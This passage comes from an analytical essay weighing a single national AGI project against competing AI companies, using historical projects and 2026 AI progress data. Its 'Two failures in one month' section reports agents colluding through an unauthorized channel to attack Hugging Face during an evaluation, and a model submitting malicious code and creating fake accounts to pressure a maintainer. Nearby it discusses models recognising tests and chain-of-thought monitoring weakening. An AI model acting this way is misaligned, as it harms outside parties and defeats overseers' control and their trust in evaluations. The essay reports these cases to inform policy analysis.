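The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because it makes the expensive outcome less likely. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. Scherer also considers building up to three prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. That lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but raises the expected time to 65.7 months, and in the worst case the fighter takes 110 months instead of 70. In this example, building prototypes in parallel delivers the fighter sooner and makes a very long delay less likely.

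Building three prototypes gives the same chance that at least one will work whether one ministry pays for all three or three companies pay for one each, as long as the designs don't all share the same flaw. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended that the US Air Force develop alternatives in parallel when it seeks a large technical advance, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. But Nelson also concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

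The Manhattan Project benefited from work outside its control. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had been developing liquid thermal diffusion, another way of separating uranium. The Army's project paid it little attention until 1944, when Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, realized that the slightly enriched uranium it produced could feed the electromagnetic plant. The Army then built a thermal diffusion plant within months, an option it had only because the Navy had funded Abelson's work from a separate budget.

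Central command sped up the Manhattan Project in some ways. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942 and within two days obtained a site in Tennessee that his predecessor had put off buying. In November the leaders decided to skip pilot plants and build full-scale plants for the three remaining processes. But the first test did not come until July 1945, though Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, had told President Roosevelt in March 1942 that a bomb was possible in 1944.

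The Manhattan Project's cost was much further from the plan. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 with an actual cost of $2.2 billion by 1946, almost 15 times as much. Congress could have cut off the funding but knew little about what it was for. In February 1944, its leaders effectively agreed to give the War Department whatever money it asked for.

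Germany's bomb research was less unified than the American project, and Gosling writes that the government's attempts to give it a coherent strategy met with little success. But the United States also had far more money and industry to spare, and its factories were not being bombed, so the comparison does not establish that centralization was why it built the bomb first.

### Who checked the dangerous steps

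Members of a single project can still take risks on their own. In 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the reactor work, had an experimental reactor built under the stands of a sports field in Chicago without telling Groves or the scientific committee. When Groves and the committee found out, they worried about a runaway chain reaction in a crowded city. Groves and a group of scientists took several days to satisfy themselves that there was little danger.

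That same year, the physicist Edward Teller suggested a larger risk, that a bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The heat from that fusion could then make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. This could happen only if fusion released energy faster than the hot air radiated it away. Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that such a chain reaction was very unlikely.

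Bethe's estimate lacked an important input because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to consult Compton, and they agreed that more experiments were necessary, but the bomb test went ahead before any were done. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation in 1946, after three bombs had exploded. Oak Ridge National Laboratory made the measurements in the early 1950s and found that fusion was even less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. For security reasons, the physicists who made the measurements did not learn directly why the results were needed.

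Accounts differ on how seriously the scientists took the danger. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Bethe as saying in 1982, "I didn't believe it from the first minute". According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), one of Teller's later co-authors had shown that ignition could not happen, and Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on it hours before the test.

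Compton reportedly said in an interview published in 1959 that he would have halted the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that the written analysis contains no such probability and no results from which to derive one. If Compton did use that threshold, he chose it without consulting the people at risk. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk is equivalent to almost 7,000 expected deaths, before counting future generations.

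The physicists were right, by a wide margin, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But an error about a different fusion reaction caused the American Castle Bravo test in 1954 to release about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times what its designers expected. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the yield. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. The government had by then founded a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos, but scientists there did not catch the mistake.

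CERN dealt with a similar question in public. Some people feared that its new collider might create dangerous black holes, so in 2008 CERN published a safety study, which a committee of outside scientists reviewed and critics disputed in the press and in court. A secret wartime weapons project could hardly have been so open. CERN was also a single project, so the difference came from secrecy and urgency more than from centralization.

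### When the centre backs one route

In the 1960s, Soviet institutes and factories built many types of computers, and programs written for one type often would not run on another. In 1969 the government chose to work with five East European allies to build a common family of computers copied from IBM's System/360. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed some of the fastest Soviet computers, objected, and others wanted to work with the British company ICL instead.

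IBM delivered its first System/360 in 1965 and announced a successor in 1970. The first Soviet copies went into production around 1972, already a generation behind. Many historians blame the decision to copy IBM for the decline of original Soviet design. Defenders reply that the copies could run a huge stock of existing software, which no Soviet design could offer. Copying also made outright failure less likely, since IBM had shown that the design worked. This centralized decision probably narrowed the range of outcomes, because it also gave up the chance of overtaking IBM.

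Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, did far more damage. In August 1948, in a speech that Stalin had edited, Lysenko told the Soviet agricultural academy that the party supported his theories. Geneticists lost their posts, and laboratories closed. Nikolai Vavilov, a plant geneticist who had built one of the world's largest seed collections, had already died in prison in 1943. Lysenko kept his influence under Nikita Khrushchev and lost it only after Khrushchev fell in 1964. During the Great Leap Forward, China adopted some of his ideas about close planting. These contributed to a famine caused mainly by the seizure of grain and the diversion of farm labour.

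Soviet ideologues planned a similar conference against modern physics for 1949, but the government called it off. The historian David Holloway connects the cancellation with the atomic bomb project, which depended on relativity and quantum mechanics. A bomb built on false physics would have failed visibly, whereas Lysenko could blame bad harvests on weather or sabotage. Geneticists were later able to work in a physics institute because Igor Kurchatov, who led the bomb project, was powerful enough to protect them.

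Japan's Fifth Generation programme was a technical bet that failed. The industry ministry started it in 1982 to build computers that could reason, using many parallel processors and programming based on formal logic. It ran for the planned ten years and cost about $400 million. The machines worked, but ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few customers wanted anything else. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

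The Japanese loss was small because the programme controlled only its own budget, and the companies that lent it researchers kept selling conventional computers. Lysenko could stop other people's research as well as direct his own, so no Soviet laboratory could openly prove him wrong. In both cases the state backed a poor idea, and the damage depended mostly on whether anyone else could try something different.

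### A public project with a private rival

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read all human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. About twenty centres in six countries did most of the work. They first mapped where each long stretch of DNA belonged and then read it piece by piece. In the mid-1990s two scientists proposed a quicker method called whole-genome shotgun sequencing, which breaks the DNA into random fragments, reads them and has a computer put them in order. The project's leaders thought this method would produce too many errors with the human genome.

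In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would use the rejected method to sequence the human genome in three years for about a tenth of the money. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, a proposal that one evaluator had turned down got a second chance with another. Within months the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001, which it later brought forward to 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public project finished in April 2003 for about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

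Competition therefore seems to have made a centralized project faster. Another explanation is the much better sequencing machines that appeared in those years, which Celera's parent company sold to both sides. Celera was also not fully independent of the public project. It used the data that the project released every day, and the project's scientists argued that Celera could not have assembled its genome without that data. Celera disputed this.

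One drawback of the race was that Celera restricted the use of genes it had sequenced first until the public project sequenced them too. The economist Heidi Williams compared these genes with others in a 2013 study and found that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent. The public project published everything it sequenced, so the restrictions lasted two years at most. If Celera had been the only project, they might have lasted much longer.

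### Many governments, one machine

CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994 and expected to finish it in 2005. A review in 2001 found that the accelerator would cost 480 million Swiss francs (about 18 per cent) more than its budget of 2.6 billion. The collider started in September 2008, but nine days later a faulty electrical connection caused a helium leak that damaged dozens of magnets. It restarted in November 2009, and in 2012 both of its main detector teams found the Higgs boson, the particle it had been built to look for.

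The United States had planned a larger collider in Texas. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after spending about $2 billion, because the expected cost had risen above $11 billion. Congress was an outside body with a veto, and it served its purpose by stopping an expensive project. Physics recovered because Europe had a second collider project.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has done much worse. The European Union, the United States, Russia, Japan, China, India and South Korea signed the agreement in 2006, when they expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and begin operating in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, the reactor will start research in 2034 and use the full fusion fuel only in 2039. The cost has passed €20 billion.

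Part of ITER's trouble comes from how its members share the work. Each contributes mostly components made by its own industry rather than cash, so parts from different continents have to fit together. In 2022 ITER disclosed defects in large, already delivered components that needed lengthy repairs. CERN, by contrast, pays for most of its machines from a common budget and had decades of experience with accelerators. Both projects need the consent of many governments, yet CERN's was three years late and ITER will be about 18 years late, so the number of governments alone cannot explain the delays.

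Delays and overruns are common in large projects of all kinds. In a 2023 book with Dan Gardner, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg analysed more than 16,000 projects. Only 8.5 per cent met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5 per cent met both and delivered the promised benefits. Information technology projects overran their budgets by 73 per cent on average. About 18 per cent of them overran by more than half their budget, with an average overrun of 447 per cent. These projects account for the entire average overrun, because the rest must have come in about 9 per cent under budget on average.

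These figures are a good reason not to trust the schedule of any large AI project, but they do not compare centralized programmes with competing ones. Private companies ran some of the projects and governments ran others, but almost none had a rival building the same thing at the same time, so the data cannot show whether splitting a project among competitors would have made it cheaper or its cost more predictable.

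### Manhattan, Apollo or neither

Most current proposals for a national AGI project refer to the Manhattan Project, a comparison that drew new criticism in the autumn of 2026. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, although she finds them useful for showing that too much depends on one person in both cases. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which does its damage directly, a released model does harm through the many people who misuse it, so the government needs time to prepare for many different threats.

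The historian Adam Tooze (2026) also argues, in *Against historic normalization*, that people choose historical analogies whose endings reassure them, and so underestimate how new the situation is. His other objection is that the atomic bomb came from a government programme, which he describes in the Financial Times as an ideal example of technocratic industrial policy. AI, by contrast, grew out of private search engines and advertising, and now depends on bond markets and very rich investors. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

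Tooze's remark bears on who could stop a project. A government that merged the AI companies would take on an industry with enormous debts and many shareholders, and might find it harder to halt than Roosevelt would have found the bomb. But the rest of Tooze's criticism is mostly about the private race that a merger would replace. The analogy can be misleading about money and still be sound about motives, which is the part Tallarita (2026) defends in *Why would anyone build it?* He searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons scientists kept working on something they knew could be catastrophic, and found some of the same reasons among AI developers.

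In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose a national programme modelled on Apollo instead, because Apollo was public, led by civilians and useful to industry as well as the military. They think a secret military project would destroy public trust and provoke China. Their programme would also fund alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in case China found a better one. This would add research routes, whereas merging companies that use the same design would not.

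Apollo met President Kennedy's deadline, landing people on the Moon in July 1969, eight years after he set it. It cost $19.4 billion. A fire in 1967 killed three astronauts and forced NASA to redesign the spacecraft. NASA had considered several ways of reaching the Moon before committing to a single one in 1962, after John Houbolt, an engineer several ranks down, bypassed his superiors to argue for it.

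The Soviet Moon programme was less centralized than the American one, even though the Soviet political system was more centralized. Soviet rocket designers led rival bureaus, each with patrons in the party or the military, and in 1964 the government gave two of them separate lunar missions with overlapping aims. Having two missions did not help because neither had enough money, and duplicated work made the shortage worse. The Soviet Moon rocket failed in all four of its test launches.

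However, the AI programme that Chessen and Martell describe is much closer to American energy research than to Apollo. They want AI for schools, hospitals, small businesses and defence, along with new power stations and national datasets. The Congressional Research Service found that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal and one customer, the government. American energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to sell in private markets. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which backed large industrial plants after the oil crises, closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and it lost political support.

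Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* made the same point about energy in 2010: neither project had depended on large numbers of people and firms adopting what it produced. A narrower AI project, aimed only at building one AGI for the state, would fit the two precedents better. But it would also keep the technology in few hands, which Chessen and Martell want to avoid. The AI Now Institute objects to both comparisons, arguing that national monopolies have not necessarily made countries more competitive.

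### The projects people remember

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are famous because they succeeded. Around the same time, the American government spent 15 years and about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, but none ever flew under nuclear power. Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, two months before he proposed the Moon landing to Congress, and nobody now proposes it as a model for AI. Remembering the successes and forgetting the failures makes state-run projects look more reliable than they are, just as it makes benevolent autocrats look more common than they are.

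Suppose that 30 per cent of crash programmes succeed, and that people remember nine out of ten successes but only one out of ten failures. Of every 100 programmes, they would remember 27 successes and 7 failures, and would think 79 per cent succeed.

Spectacular failures are memorable too, and this distorts the apparent spread of outcomes as well as the average. Suppose 10 per cent of centralized programmes are triumphs, 10 per cent are disasters and 80 per cent are mediocre. If people remember nine in ten of the extreme cases but only one in ten of the mediocre ones, each type makes up about a third of the remembered programmes. Scoring a triumph as 1, a mediocre result as 0 and a disaster as −1 gives a true variance of 0.2, but a variance of about 0.7 among remembered programmes. A list of extreme cases such as Los Alamos and Lysenkoism would therefore make the outcomes of centralized projects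 look highly variable even if most were mediocre.

The record of competing projects is also incomplete. Celera is famous, but few people could name the biotechnology companies that failed in the same years, and a company that fails quietly leaves fewer documents than a government programme that has to account for its spending. A fair comparison would list all the centralized and competing projects before anyone knew the results, then follow each one to its end. The eight projects here were not chosen that way. They include a centralized project that funded rival routes, one that banned them and one that sped up when a competitor appeared, but they can't be used to estimate how often any of these happens.

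## Speed and failures in AI development among competing companies

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the competing companies that a single project would replace, published figures on their own progress. AI companies rarely share such figures, so outsiders can now judge the speed of development under competition a little better.

### How fast the companies are moving

The figures concern pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

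*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that publishing the data would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year before February 2026 and by about 17 per cent a year afterwards.

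AI progress overall may not have sped up sevenfold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar pretraining scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In that time, its models improved mainly through later stages of training and through learning to reason at length before answering. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was simply catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's view, the company solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

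Broader capability indexes do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which pretraining loss does not measure.

Progress also accelerated earlier, around the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found this acceleration in three of four capability measures. The fourth allows a model only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread of comments begun that year, splits one such index by company and shows that only OpenAI accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, which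 let it catch up. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies benefited from the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, about a year apart.

If so, competition delayed the spread of a valuable technique by about a year, and a merged project might have used it everywhere at once. But a merged project run by OpenAI's managers might also have had the same two-year stall in pretraining, with no rival to overtake it.

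### What pooling would add

The argument that a single project would be faster rests mostly on computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that an American national project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 if it pooled the companies' chips and spent the same share of GDP as Apollo did at its peak. That would be about two years ahead of the trend. The run would use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's training and 200 times the threshold in Forethought's draft treaty.

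The estimate needs updating. Nobody has started such a project and the end of 2027 is only a year away, so that date looks out of reach. The companies can also raise more money themselves than they could in 2025. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is preparing to list on the stock market. The more money private investors supply, the less there is for the state to add.

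A rough calculation shows how much time a larger run saves. If the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year and pooling makes it k times as large, the project reaches any given size ln k / ln g years sooner. Forethought has proposed paying for runs three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen. The growth rates here are illustrative:

| Yearly growth in the largest run | Three times as large | Ten times as large |
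|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 12 months sooner | 25 months sooner |
| Fivefold | 8 months sooner | 17 months sooner |

This is a one-time gain because the companies can merge only once. After that, the project's computing power would grow only as fast as it could buy chips and electricity.

AI progress depends on ideas as well as chips. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public datasets and published designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two effects multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

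Suppose that merging the companies tripled the size of the largest run but halved the rate of such progress, because fewer teams were trying different things. Halving the rate here means that gains that used to take one year would take two. The merged project would still be ahead for about three and a half years. But Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours that efficiency at the companies improves tenfold a year. If merging halved that rate, the project would lose its advantage in about eleven months. Pooling is therefore most likely to save time if AGI is close, and least likely if many discoveries are still needed.

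Davidson also gives a reason pooling might do better than this. Many new techniques help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one design saves 10 per cent at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A pooled project could test such techniques in runs large enough for them to help, and could combine secrets that the companies now keep from each other. Patel and Han's experiments stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, so they would not have shown most of this benefit.

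(Strictly, a technique that is 1.1 times as efficient saves about 9 per cent of the computation.)

The merger would also take time. When runs grow fivefold a year, an eight-month halt to move to secure buildings, vet staff and agree on a chain of command would cancel the whole gain from tripling the run. Some researchers would probably leave. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many of its recruits chose the company for some responsible practice, and such people might not follow their employer into a secret state programme. Security clearances could exclude others. There is no good estimate of these losses, and they could easily be as large as the gain.

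### When one company slows down alone

In his essay published on 30 November, Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before starting. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

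The effect on when dangerous AI arrives seems to be much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate as two to three days, which Lifland considers slightly too low. The company paused one training run but continued its research, so its staff and existing models could keep improving the methods for the next run.

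Anthropic also promised a "waiting period", as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days from every company. Lifland, and separately Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated the effects if such waits applied throughout the period of rapid progress:

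| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The delays can exceed a single waiting period because the company waits again with each new model. They are still short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two. The two sets of estimates agree well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so an error in that model would affect them equally.

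Rivals further limit how much a company can delay the first dangerous system by stopping work. If a company is L days ahead of the next one and stops all its work for d days, that system arrives later by d or L days, whichever is smaller. A company with a three-week lead that stopped for six weeks would delay the system by three weeks, and a company in second place would not delay it at all. A single American project would have no domestic rival to overtake it, so if it were six months ahead of China, a six-week stop would delay the system by the full six weeks.

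In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the competing companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone down together.

Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He calculates that 14-day waits over six more generations of models would delay development by at most 84 days, and objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer waits unless its competitors do. Lifland would also prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, but mainly to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He thinks making the risk very small would take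 many years, far longer than the American lead.

A company that slows down alone might still influence the others. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence doesn't justify the faster development if even the best company's standards are far too low.

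In one recent example of imitation, OpenAI published its loss data and, twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, saying he was responding in kind. But releasing a graph is a far smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run, and it is too early to know whether any rival will match Anthropic's delay.

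### Two failures in one month

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

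In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its investigation in October and said that no harm resulted.

Both companies' models went beyond the limits of a security test and affected outsiders, possibly because the companies use similar methods. After pretraining, both use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and may teach it to use any means available. But the tests were also similar, and the models may have reached the necessary skill at about the same time. The models' behaviour also differed, since one case involved hundreds of agents working together and the other involved deceiving a person.

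The shared date is weak evidence. If two companies each have one serious incident a year, in a random month and independently of each other, both incidents will fall in the same month one year in twelve on average. The correlation between the companies' monthly records for such a year would be 1, the highest possible value. A useful estimate would need many more incidents and a count of the tests in which nothing went wrong.

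Companies that use similar methods may still fail at different times. If a technique reaches one company a year before another, as nostalgebraist suggests happened with reinforcement learning, the first company's accidents can warn the second. This advantage of having several companies depends on accidents being disclosed and on the first one being small enough to learn from.

The companies' safety checks may be more closely correlated than their models. Many developers look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Pachocki expects the dominant methods of auditing alignment to work less well as pretraining improves, and expects models to recognise tests more often. Merging the companies would not help, because the merged project would probably use the same methods. Several reviewers who all relied on those methods would tend to miss the same flaw, so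 the project would need checks that work in different ways.

Outside bodies investigated both incidents and published their findings. A secret national project might not allow outside investigations or let their findings be published. Amodei wants the law to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. A single project could admit such evaluators too, but they would offer less protection if its security rules stopped them from publishing.

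### Agreements short of a merger

Competing companies could also slow down together. When Amodei called for this in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*), although Nvidia's chief executive had already dissented. In the White House accord signed that month, the companies pledged to set common safety standards and best practices. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

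Pachocki's proposal is the most specific. Under it, developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading the chain of thought. He expects major new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

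Perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, but the second company's tokenizer splits it into 30 per cent more tokens. If the first company's loss is 0.90 per token, the second's is 0.90/1.3, or 0.69, so only the second appears to have reached the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove that distortion. The companies would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

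A more serious problem, as Kaplan notes, is that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone, set just beyond GPT-4's level in 2023, might have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over the next two and a half years. Direct tests of capability would cover this later training, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Lifland favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would restrain progress without requiring anyone to judge how dangerous each model is.

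Any of these agreements would need enforcement, because a limit stops the leading company first, and that company has to trust the others to stop when they reach it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training if the risk is unacceptable. Lifland expects many disputed decisions but agrees, because he trusts the companies' judgement less than the government's. Parekh writes that in June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. A state can evidently restrict several companies without merging them, though keeping a model off the market does not stop its developer from using it for research.

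### One history

The record of these companies is not enough to determine how a single project would have performed. A direct comparison would require a merged project with the same chips and ideas over the same years, and no one ran one. Competition alone also cannot explain why OpenAI's pretraining sped up in February 2026, because several of these companies were competing both before and after then.

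The spread of possible outcomes is even harder to judge, because estimating a variance takes at least two cases and we can observe only one history. Companies can be compared on speed or security, but if one of them caused a global catastrophe, they would all share that outcome.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is only slightly reassuring. About four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the risk had been the same each year and independent between years, there would have been a 5 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for all four years even with a yearly risk of 53 per cent. The real risk was surely much lower, because the earlier models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. That will not be true of AGI, whether its development is centralized or split among competing companies.

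## How far the evidence carries over to a single AI project

There is only one history of AI development, so anyone predicting how a single AI project would behave has to use evidence from countries and older research programmes. A finding from these sources applies to an AI project only if its causes would also operate there.

### From countries to laboratories

Some likely causes of the wider spread in growth under autocracy would not apply to a single AI project. Poverty, civil war and dependence on oil all make growth more erratic and are more common in autocracies, but a merged American project would operate in a rich country with a varied economy. Easterly points out that if these conditions cause the spread and autocracy only occurs alongside them, the spread is not evidence about the effects of political systems. In that case, it would not be evidence about the effects of centralizing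 AI development either.

The leader explanation is harder to judge, because the director of an AI project could matter more or less than a country's ruler does. A ruler affects GDP only through the choices of millions of farmers, firms and officials, whereas a director decides directly which method to scale up and when to launch, which should make the director's judgement matter more. Yet Berry and Fowler found little sign that chief executives affect company performance, and a company resembles a project more than a country does. However, customers and rivals limit how badly a chief executive can do, and a single project would have fewer of both.

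The shock explanation applies more clearly to a laboratory. Easterly cites work by Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast, who think that competition makes mature democracies more diversified and innovative, which gives them more ways to absorb a shock. A project that relies on one method has few ways to absorb a shock, so the inference is stronger for it than for a project that pays for several methods, as the Manhattan Project did.

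A democracy can also run a centralized project, as the United States did with Apollo. Elections, courts and newspapers would keep working during it, which weakens the comparison with Mobutu's Zaire. The comparison is also weaker because American agencies are more capable than those of most autocracies. Knutsen cites his own earlier finding that growth depends much more on state capacity under autocracy than under democracy, perhaps because agencies that follow rules limit what a ruler can do on a whim. But Hastings-Woodhouse still warns that an incautious or insecure project under direct US government control might harm national security more than the status quo does. Secrecy could also exempt the project from the usual checks, and a powerful enough project might weaken the democracy that created it, a risk that growth statistics can't measure because they contain no example of a laboratory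 that changed its country's regime.

The difference in timing strengthens the inference. Over several decades, a country's good and bad years largely offset each other, as do its good and bad rulers. An AGI project whose result depended on one launch decision would have no later years to make up for a mistake.

The world also has many countries, and Botswana's economy kept growing when Zaire's collapsed. If the world's only AGI project stagnated or fell under a dictator's control, no comparable project could take its place, so the same spread of outcomes would be more serious than it is for a country. Having several projects doesn't protect against accidents that kill everyone, though, and in the weakest-link calculation it adds to the danger. The comparison with countries may therefore overstate or understate the risk of a single project, depending on the kind of failure.

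Growth studies mostly assume that one country's change of regime does not affect other countries' growth, but merging the American laboratories might lead China to merge its own. Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought could not tell whether that would make the race between the two countries better or worse.

The claim that centralization brings speed carries over least well to a single AI project. Autocracies have not grown faster than democracies on average, and they seem to do best while adopting technology that richer countries already use, but a project trying to build AGI has no existing AGI to copy.

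### What small samples can show

Older technology projects are a closer match, but there are few of them. Suppose historians found 20 projects comparable to a single AGI project, and none had caused a global catastrophe. If each had the same independent risk r of causing one, the chance of none of the 20 doing so would be (1 − r)²⁰. That chance is 5 per cent when r is 13.9 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level we still couldn't rule out a risk of about one in seven per project.

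The rule of three, a shortcut, gives nearly the same answer. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases without an event, here 3/20 or 15 per cent. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and it becomes more accurate in larger samples. The full formula, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for early medical trials, also allows other confidence levels. For 20 projects without an event, the limit is 7.7 per cent at 80 per cent confidence and 20.6 per cent at 99 per cent. Getting the 95 per cent limit below 1 per cent would take about 300 such projects.

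*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any count of zero how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Historical projects were not examined thoroughly. Few people knew in 1945 that physicists had considered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and other projects may have had close calls that nobody wrote down. Most of these projects also could not have killed everyone, whatever went wrong. Apollo, for example, provides no evidence about extinction risk, so assuming even 20 comparable projects is generous.

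Measuring the spread of outcomes takes more cases still. Suppose that the spreads of results for centralized and competing projects differed in the same proportion as Knutsen's standard deviations, 3.2 and 2.1. If results are normally distributed, the logarithm of a variance estimated from n projects has a variance of about 2/(n − 1), and the difference between two such logarithms has a variance of 4/(n − 1). The true difference is ln(3.2²/2.1²), or 0.84. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error:

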